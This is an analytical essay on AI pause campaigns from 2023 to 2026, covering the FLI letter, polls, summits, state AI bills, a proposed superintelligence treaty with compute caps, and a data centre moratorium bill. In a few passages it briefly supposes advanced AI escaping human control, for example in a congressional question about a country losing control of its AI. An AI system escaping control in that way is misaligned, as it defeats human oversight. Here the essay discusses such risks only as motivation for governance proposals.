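The best-known call to limit AI development itself took far less effort than the campaign against autonomous weapons, which spent 13 years in diplomatic meetings. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. No laboratory did. The letter may still have helped if it contributed to the burst of government activity later that year, though it may also have done harm if it provoked the opposition that organised over the next two years.

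### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would oversee. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It did not mention a treaty, though a pause that covered every key developer would have needed some agreement between countries.

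Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign the letter, according to *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were also among them. The total eventually passed 31,000, but few signatories worked at the leading AI laboratories. The early list also contained some false names, including Chinese president Xi Jinping's.

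Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told Albergotti (2023) six months later, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He thought many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites, and his "key goal" was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Musk said that June that he hadn't expected anyone to agree to a pause, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Another signatory, the mathematician Olle Häggström, said in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure* that the six months were there "for concreteness", to get a discussion going.

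Tegmark's claim that he never expected the letter to bring about a pause is believable, although he has an obvious reason to say so now that the request has failed. At least one sympathetic reader saw the letter that way at the time. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi valued the pause almost entirely for its symbolism and the groundwork it would lay. By Tegmark's account, the letter was a deliberate attempt to move the Overton window.

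The letter did not bring about the pause it called for. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, told Analytics India Magazine that any company that stopped would have lost ground to less careful rivals. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but OpenAI never agreed to a pause. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the month he signed the letter, which made it easy for critics to call the letter a ploy to let him catch up.

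### A majority in the polls from the start

Pollsters began asking about a pause within days of the letter. YouGov first asked 20,810 American adults and found 69% in favour. Its question mentioned the letter's more than 1,000 signatories and their warning of "profound risks", but gave no arguments against a pause. YouGov then tried three wordings on a new sample of 1,000. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, surveyed 2,444 adults, gave them a short statement from each side and let them choose a neutral answer. AI Impacts lists other polls from that year, including one for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution. The last row of the table comes from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025).

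| Poll | What the question proposed | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April 2023 | Six-month pause on some AI development, with the letter's warning | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | The same pause, with no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | The same pause, with the letter's warning | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | The same pause, with the warning and a reply from critics | 60% | 20% |
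| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Pause on some AI research, with a statement from each side | 51% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 2023 | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger rules exist | 67% | 16% |

Clearly more people support a pause than oppose one, however pollsters word the question. But the figures do not show the shift Tegmark described when he told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter". The poll he cited in September 2023 found about two thirds in favour of some kind of pause, roughly the same share that YouGov had first found in April and that Verasight found two years later.

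Polls on regulation, which go back further, suggest that most Americans already supported it before the letter. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, a Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE found that 82% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI. The best hint of a shift comes from a question about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University found 55% in favour in January 2023, and Rethink Priorities found 70% in April. But the two pollsters used different methods, and both GPT-4 and the letter came out between the two polls.

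This resembles the nuclear freeze, which most Americans supported before they had heard of the campaign for it. The steady numbers are evidence against Holly Elmore's expectation that a pause would become more popular as people grew used to the idea, and equally against the fear that hearing about it would put the public off.

The support was also shallow. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life. It also estimated that 4% thought AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war. More encouragingly for campaigners, support for a pause did not vary by party, although Democrats favored a regulator more than Republicans did.

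More recent surveys suggest that the public favours caution in general more than any specific policy. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. Supporters and opponents of a pause can each cite one of these polls.

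### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it at first, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such worries only in private. He kept it to 22 words because a long list of policies would have divided the signatories.

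Tegmark had hoped to make it safe for people to say such things, so the statement looks like a success for the pause letter. The chief executives may also have found it easier to sign a mild statement after the letter had made a radical demand. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance" (Fortune, 2023), and then signed a sentence with no technical content. But he may have preferred a document that asked nothing of his company. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues also give little reason to expect that a radical goal pursued by ordinary means would help moderates much.

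About a week after the statement appeared, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as The San Juan Daily Star reported. They promised to work together on the risks but accepted no limits on what companies could build. Sunak also proposed an expert panel, modelled on the one for climate change, to report on the science. The British government chose Bengio to lead that report, so signing the pause letter had evidently not excluded him from official work on AI.

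### What officials said had moved them

ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, so the letter appeared just as millions of people were discovering what the technology could do. Many governments would have responded even without the letter. In late March, Italy's privacy regulator ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT over its handling of personal data, a complaint unrelated to the letter. The best way to separate the letter's influence from that of the products is to look at how officials explained their decisions.

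Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), including the two leading its work on the EU's AI Act, gave the letter its clearest official credit. Within a month, they announced that they agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed political attention. They asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission to convene a global summit, and promised to include rules for the most general models in the AI Act. The letter had demanded a moratorium, so this was a generous reading of it, but it was close to what Tegmark later said he wanted.

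Even these politicians mentioned the spread of powerful AI before they mentioned the letter. They rejected its more alarmist passages, and Dragos Tudorache, one of the group, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News. EU governments had proposed provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022, so the letter probably strengthened the case for rules that negotiators were already discussing. No document connects the members' request for a summit with Sunak's decision to hold one.

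In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak credited the later extinction statement, quoting it in full and arguing that leaders had to take such risks seriously when the biggest developers warned of them. He did not mention the pause letter, and his answer was "not to rush to regulate". ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) also links the summit's announcement to the alarm that the extinction statement had caused.

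A third account, in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), is harder to interpret. It describes Sunak asking the three chief executives at a Downing Street meeting in May 2023 why they had signed the extinction statement, but by TIME's own dates the meeting took place about a week before the statement came out. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people who described the meeting may have misremembered. Britain had in any case set up its AI task force in April, a few weeks after the pause letter and before the extinction statement. Officials modelled the task force on the country's vaccine unit, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

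In Washington, the technology itself seems to have had more influence than the letter. When Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, explained that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog and read bad poetry written by AI. Fortune reported that Biden had also discussed AI for months with his cabinet, science advisers, executives and civil society groups, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain, though Reed said he was alarmed before that. The order required developers to share safety test results and set out guidance on labelling AI-generated content. This overlaps with the letter's list, but it is weak evidence of the letter's influence because policy researchers had proposed both ideas earlier.

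Tegmark also credited the letter with hearings in the Senate. The best known was held by the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May (*Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). Gary Marcus, a professor who had signed the letter, testified alongside Altman, so the letter may have affected who was invited and what they discussed. But ChatGPT itself may also have prompted the hearing, since the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened it by playing a computer-generated imitation of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written.

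On this evidence, the letter deserves some credit for the European politicians' appeal and perhaps for the extinction statement, but little for Bletchley or the executive order. Its effect could be somewhat larger, since politicians do not always admit which petition influenced them. Britain's prime minister cited a different document, which described a danger and left governments to decide how to respond. This suggests that warning of the danger had more influence than demanding a pause, which counts slightly against early treaty proposals.

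### Critics answer the letter

The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" as soon as it appeared. About two weeks later, in his newsletter piece *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) called the attention it had received a "wake-up call". He thought "AI doomsayers" had been better than optimists at telling the public what AI meant, and he urged the optimists to speak up. This is backlash in the strict sense, because he named the pause proposal as his reason for organising a reply.

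Ng also had substantive objections. Only governments could enforce a pause, and he thought their intervention would be even worse for competition and innovation. He also doubted that six months would matter, since he expected human-level AI to take decades. Carl Shulman made a similar complaint, that time in 2023 was worth little, although he feared the technology and Ng did not.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called a blanket six-month pause "foolish" and "anti-humanist" at a London conference that September, Fortune reported. Hoffman had helped to found an AI company, Inflection, and sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, so he already had reason to favour faster development. Within a day of the letter's release, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank friendly to large technology companies, argued that the United States should accelerate because China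 would not stop, according to Fortune. American officials and companies had been making that argument about AI for years.

The letter also annoyed people who might have been allies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Tech Policy Press that he liked the idea of a pause but wanted it to cover systems already in use and include a plan for what would follow. The linguist Emily Bender, who had co-written a paper cited in the letter's first footnote, complained that the letter exaggerated what AI could do. Bender wanted more regulation, but Ng, who opposed it, recommended her critique to his readers.

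"Doomer" became the usual insult for anyone who worried about extinction. The word predates the letter, and opponents applied it just as freely to people who had never asked for a pause. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a long essay that compared the fear of AI to a cult. His firm later became one of the main funders of political opposition to AI regulation. The essay is therefore the closest thing to a link between the alarm about AI in 2023 and the firm's political spending in 2025, though the firm also had large investments in AI companies to protect.

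In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to AI safety work, was paying for fellows in congressional offices and government agencies. Critics told the paper that the fellows might steer policy towards remote dangers and licensing rules that would suit the leading companies. The reporting damaged safety advocates' reputation as disinterested experts. But the people it covered had sought influence quietly rather than through public demands, and the story would have been newsworthy even without the letter.

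### The Paris summit of 2025

The Bletchley summit led to others, and the third in the series, held in Paris in February 2025, turned away from safety. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. The US vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

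Impatience with years of warnings, including the pause letter, may have contributed to the mood. But Vance's speech concentrated on European regulation of American companies, competition with authoritarian states, and large firms that ask for safety rules to keep out smaller ones. The last complaint applies more to the chief executives who signed the extinction statement than to the people who wanted those executives' laboratories to stop. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and wanted more like it. The American position had changed mainly because Donald Trump had won the election, and he had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office.

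### The campaign against state laws

With no federal law in place, American states began to pass their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again that autumn and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

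Supporters of overriding state AI laws argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and still beat China. Trump's order singled out Colorado's law, which deals with discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending and does not pause AI development.

The industry also began to fund election campaigns. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million. Meta set up its own committees. Leading the Future's organisers spoke of powerful forces that wanted to slow AI down, so their appeal did draw on the idea of a pause. But they copied their method from a cryptocurrency committee that had spent heavily in 2024, though no one had called for a pause in that industry. They first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, over his bill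 on safety plans and incident reports. The committees later spent far more in the 2026 midterm elections.

### What happened to a moderate bill

California's SB 1047 is the best available test of whether the call for a pause made milder measures harder to enact. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, less than a year after the letter. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report dangerous incidents. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

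OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did Andrew Ng and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Opponents warned that it would drive companies out of California and destroy open-source AI, and some claimed, misleadingly, that it would send programmers to prison. In August 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, dropped a proposed new agency and the penalties for perjury, and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but OpenAI remained opposed. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

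The attacks might have stemmed from the pause campaign. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Musk, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the pause letter, supported it. Opponents could tell legislators that people who wanted to stop AI had written the bill as a first step, and some dismissed its supporters as doomers. If the campaign did lead to the attacks, the letter did the damage that critics of early pushes fear.

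Alternatively, the fight may show that moderation does little to protect a proposal. Companies had good reason to resist audits and lawsuits, whoever proposed them. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not complain that it was extreme.

Colorado's discrimination law had no connection with pause advocates or fears of extinction, yet it received much the same treatment. The industry fought it hard enough that the legislature postponed it in 2025, before it took effect. This favours the second of the two explanations.

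California's next bill also counts against spillover. Wiener's SB 53, introduced in 2025, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and new grounds for lawsuits. Anthropic endorsed it, most other companies resisted much less than before, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The bill had become much easier to comply with, while Wiener's associations had not changed and a campaign for a ban on superintelligence was about to begin. The veto had also led Newsom to commission an expert report, which gave him political cover for signing.

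New York followed with Bores's bill, the RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires safety plans, as well as incident reports within 72 hours, and takes effect in January 2027. The bill's moderation helped it become law but did not stop Leading the Future from targeting Bores as a warning to others a month before the signing.

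The two readings can both be partly true, because a company that dislikes a bill's costs will use any insult available against it. But the opponents' behaviour tracked what each measure would cost them much more closely than it tracked who had signed the letter. If nobody had called for a pause, the same companies would very probably still have opposed SB 1047, with slightly fewer arguments.

### The four questions

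1. **What blocked adoption?** No company would stop while its rivals continued, and no government was ready to force them all to. The letter came with no means of verification and no agreement with China. A later request would have met the same competitive pressure, though its backers could have used the time to prepare a plan.
2. **What grew afterwards?** Discussion of extreme risks became respectable in 2023, and governments created safety institutes, a series of summits and an international scientific report. The letter helped at the margin, most visibly in the European Parliament. Support for a pause was high from the first poll and stayed there. California and New York later enacted transparency laws, which owe more to the fight over SB 1047 than to the letter.
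3. **What costs followed?** The letter provoked Ng and other optimists to organise a reply, irritated some natural allies and gave opponents of regulation an easy target. It did not shut its signatories out of government work. Any damage to SB 1047 was probably small beside the companies' objections to the bill itself.
4. **What else could explain the outcome?** ChatGPT and GPT-4 account for most of the attention that governments paid to AI in 2023. Commercial interest, rivalry with China and the 2024 US election account for most of the resistance that followed.

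## The campaign to ban superintelligence, October 2025 to August 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released the Statement on Superintelligence, a much shorter text with a bigger demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement sets no end date and does not say who would enforce the ban. Over the following months, campaigners took the idea to legislators in several countries, researchers drafted a treaty to implement it, and two members of the US Congress proposed stopping data centre construction.

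More than 1,500 people signed the statement early on, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. An activist's *AI Safety Briefing* put the total above 136,000 by April 2026, more than four times the number who signed the 2023 letter. The Canadian site PACC lists eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress from both parties among the signatories. Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once President Obama's national security adviser, both signed.

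But former officials risk little by signing a statement, and serving legislators were already discussing superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a congressional hearing in June 2025 at which Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country losing control of its AI could produce an independent superintelligent actor. Representative Dusty Johnson told a witness that the testimony had probably frightened many committee members.

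### What British and Canadian lawmakers signed

ControlAI, which campaigns for an AI treaty, approached lawmakers one at a time. It began in Britain in November 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By its own count, it has since briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office, and more than 100 lawmakers support its campaign. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

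The British lawmakers backed binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain, which they signed, warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of such regulation. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wants countries to prohibit superintelligence, and said so in California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. A reader of that article could easily think the lawmakers also supported a ban.

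ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada goes further and calls for the country to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. More than 30 MPs and senators backed it at the launch, days before the government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's list names only 13 people, one of whom signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs, so much of the total seems to come from one party's decision.

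| | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| What supporters ask for | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | An international regime prohibiting superintelligent AI |
| Lawmakers briefed | More than 150 | More than 120 |
| Supporters | More than 100 | More than 30 |
| What followed in parliament | Two debates and a proposed amendment | Testimony to four committees |

The milder British text has attracted more supporters, but the British campaign is also older, so the gap does not show how many lawmakers a demand for a ban puts off. The campaign had barely started in Germany, where ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* named one supporter and still said that "Canada should negotiate" the regime.

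The British amendment, which ControlAI advised on, would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs support it, far too few to pass it. ControlAI also had lawyers draft a whole bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. The government's own AI bill has stalled. In April 2026, Connor Leahy, who had attacked AI safety researchers in 2023 for hiding their real views, testified for ControlAI before a Canadian Senate committee. ControlAI says it briefed 120 Canadian lawmakers in just over nine months.

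These results are modest, but about three people did most of the parliamentary work in Britain, and there is no sign that the lawmakers who signed lost standing. That counts against the fear that talking about extinction discredits anyone who does it. But none of these lawmakers has had to vote for a ban. Many members of Congress supported the nuclear freeze until it would have meant giving up a missile, and the lawmakers on the British and Canadian lists have not faced a choice like that.

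### A treaty that no government had asked for

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an executive council, which could admit other powerful states later. The council would be kept small so that it could change the rules quickly, which is hard to do under a consensus rule like the CCW's.

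The central rule limits the computing that anyone may use to train a model. The draft measures this in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The ceiling on training compute is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that much compute to train. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

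To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and gather them in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside these facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number is so small because a larger cluster would reach 10²⁴ operations sooner. If each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips need about two years. But they need only about a week to reach 10²², so someone with a small unmonitored cluster could still carry out training that requires approval.

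Better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this, and would often have to judge what a researcher was trying to achieve. The Acheson–Lilienthal report found the same weakness in inspecting nuclear plants. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt their projects if necessary.

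Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. An appendix therefore sets out how to adopt the agreement in stages, starting from present conditions. A government could take a step it was ready for without first accepting the whole plan. This resembles Evan Hubinger's recommendation to start with small wins.

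A staged treaty still faces the Baruch Plan's problem of who has to give something up first. If an early stage required China to declare where its chips were, China would have given up valuable information even if the later stages never came.

Scher and colleagues also give a reason not to wait. They expect verification to get harder with time, because chips will spread, more factories will make them and AI may speed up its own development. Carl Shulman expected the politics to get easier. Both could be right, in which case the best period for a treaty would be fairly short.

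### What later papers added

An agreement to stop also needs a rule for starting again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when governments should raise a computing limit like the one in the draft. The paper surveys eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies the conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly set rules for a state that wants to leave early.

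Scher and colleagues suggest waiting to resume development until there is an established consensus that alignment methods, which make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, would work on superintelligence. Finke sees a problem with leaving that decision to an expert panel, because governments may weigh the risks differently and may not want to be bound by the experts' judgment. Finke instead recommends a fixed period, with a new organisation that would begin work at the start and specify the conditions for resuming development at the end.

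States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the treaty began building one to catch up, the members would have time to respond.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause between two rivals would hold. In the paper's main example, the leader is six months ahead, and the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That help fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

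If both stop, each can still gain by restarting in secret. Meanwhile they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A cheat could therefore cover the same distance faster as the pause goes on. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. With less time to respond, each side needs more monitoring to deter the other, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth:

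| Change to the example | How long both sides would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both sides do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Gan assumed the values behind these figures, so the exact months mean little. The mechanism is more useful, because it shows how a treaty weakens every month if it freezes AI models but lets countries keep accumulating chips. Gan applies this to Plan A, a published scenario in which the United States and China pause for five years. A long pause would probably also need a cap on chips or very cheap monitoring.

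So the draft has helped specialists lay the groundwork for a treaty. Finke's paper builds on it directly, and Gan's addresses a weakness that any similar treaty would have. This resembles what Kingdon calls softening up, but so far only researchers have used the draft, and no government is known to have formally proposed it.

### The data centre moratorium bill

The bill that reached Congress had a different origin. In 2025 hundreds of groups led by Food and Water Watch, an environmental organisation, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres because of their energy and water use (Portuondo 2026, *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives*). That December, Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the idea. According to Davidson (2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*), he was probably the first member of Congress to do so.

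On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would immediately halt data centre construction until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared in the gains, and that data centres did not raise electricity prices or damage the environment (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. The announcement cites the 2023 pause letter in support, so the letter did give legislators something to use, though only three years later.

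Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. It also covers the expansion of existing data centres and requires their operators to report on finances, water, energy and wages. Her announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists nine cosponsors, all Democrats, in a chamber of 435.

Two Democratic senators attacked the AI data center moratorium as soon as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed it. Mark Warner of Virginia called it "idiocy" and said it would let China move faster, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). John Fetterman of Pennsylvania wrote, "A moratorium is China First," according to Fox News' *Fetterman slams AI data center moratorium proposal*.

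Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican and a fierce critic of AI companies, was more sympathetic but did not endorse the bill. Asked about a moratorium that day, he warned that residents would start rejecting data centres unless Congress protected their electricity bills and water, according to St. Joseph Post's *Missouri U.S. Senator on data center moratorium* (2026). Deseret News' *Lawmakers want to ban AI data centers* (2026) reported that by May the bill had made little progress and had exposed divisions among Democrats.

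### Leicht's argument, tested against the record

About a week after the announcement, Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. He thinks AI is developing under unusually good conditions, because training depends on huge data centres that governments can see, several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He would rather start with transparency rules, add independent audits, and then write narrow laws for whatever problems the auditors find.

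Leicht expected moderates to avoid a cause that appeals to the left of one party and the right of the other. Most bills need votes from 60 of the 100 senators. He notes that earlier ideas popular with both Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, achieved little.

Moderates did keep away, but the alliance he described hardly existed. No Republican cosponsored the House bill. In January, Hawley had said data centres were a matter for local voters, according to a Business Insider report reposted by newscontroller (2026). Moderates mostly cited China as their reason. Senator Tim Kaine, another Virginia Democrat, told News From The States that a moratorium would let competitors catch up with and overtake the United States.

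In August Sanders sent AI chief executives a letter urging them to pause development, a broader demand than his earlier one. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 about the demand, and none endorsed it. But by late August candidates in the 2026 midterm elections had taken up the narrower idea of a data centre pause. They included the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania, and the Democratic nominee for governor in Ohio. New York had also passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres.

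Advocates can reasonably cite that list in reply to Leicht, since most Democrats who were asked about the idea in late 2025 had rejected it. The evidence that the bill caused the change is weaker. Sanders himself said when he announced it that more than 100 communities had already passed moratoriums and 12 states were considering them. In a Fox News poll, 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, so candidates had good reason to follow those voters even without Sanders's bill.

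Leicht also predicted that condemning a pause would become an easy way for politicians to look reasonable while proposing something milder. Warner and Fetterman seemed to confirm this on the first day. But five months later, almost none of the presidential hopefuls criticised Sanders. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest when he told Axios, "A pause is fine — but then what?" About half did not reply.

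Fetterman kept up his attacks and denounced "AI doomsdaying" in August, but he now seemed to think they could hurt him politically. According to *Sen. Fetterman Backs Pres. Trump's Stance on Data Centers* (2026), he said there was "nothing more damaging to a Democrat than agreeing with Trump AND data centers". Leicht's prediction has failed so far, at least among Democrats, probably because data centres became so unpopular. It might still hold for a pause in AI research, because research does not raise people's electricity bills.

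Leicht also argued that no moderate stood to gain by contrast with the radicals. Leicht thought that Warner and Fetterman had rejected the whole premise of the bill, and that any moderate who did borrow from it would take the popular complaints about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk. The experiments on radical flanks also give little reason to expect that radical goals alone would help moderates.

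He was largely right about this. The milder proposals mostly concern electricity. Sen. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal announced a bill that would make data centres supply their own power, but they did so in February, too early for it to be a response to the moratorium bill (Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*, 2026). In September, Republican senator Katie Britt wanted to write President Trump's data centre pledge into law, according to Semafor's *Britt: Congress should turn Trump's data center pledge into law*.

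One moderate effort did concern AI risk itself. In September, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that, according to people who knew about the talks, the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of extinction. The talks can't be credited to the moratorium bill, but they are evidence against Leicht's warning that a failed pause would leave AI politics much worse, because senior members of both parties were still willing to work on the subject six months later.

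### A national pause without a treaty

Leicht's most serious objection is about what would happen if the campaign succeeded. Politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries, so they would put off a treaty that could take years. Safety advocates would be the weakest members of the coalition and would lose arguments over the details. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, and a single country that refused to join a later treaty could become a haven for AI development.

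The advocates' replies deal with only part of this. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a response on the forum LessWrong, points out that Leicht admits a government could enact a pause, and criticizes him for never specifying the narrow laws he proposes. A comment on the post adds that the moratorium bill already contains a ban on chip exports. But Leicht had discussed that ban, and he thinks it would fail over time because supply chains would move and other countries already have chips.

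Congress has not passed a national pause, so nobody can check the prediction directly. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, agree with much of it, since they estimate that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone. In Gan's example, a halted leader has 12 months. The example also suggests that slowing the follower's research would lengthen that time, which is a point in favour of export controls.

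The bill's terms also support Leicht's argument. Congress could end the moratorium by passing domestic safeguards, and the announcement does not make a treaty a condition. The export ban puts pressure on other countries to pass similar laws but does not commit any of them to stop. For anyone who wants an international agreement, this is the best reason to be wary of the bill, and it would apply just as much if the bill were popular.

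### Counting the members of Congress who discuss advanced AI

Campaigners also measure momentum by how many members of Congress talk about AI risk. A mid-2026 tally counted 40 sitting members, about 7% of Congress, who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. According to the same tally, only about three had gone much further. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to require testing of frontier AI for dangers such as loss of control, and Sanders had proposed his moratorium.

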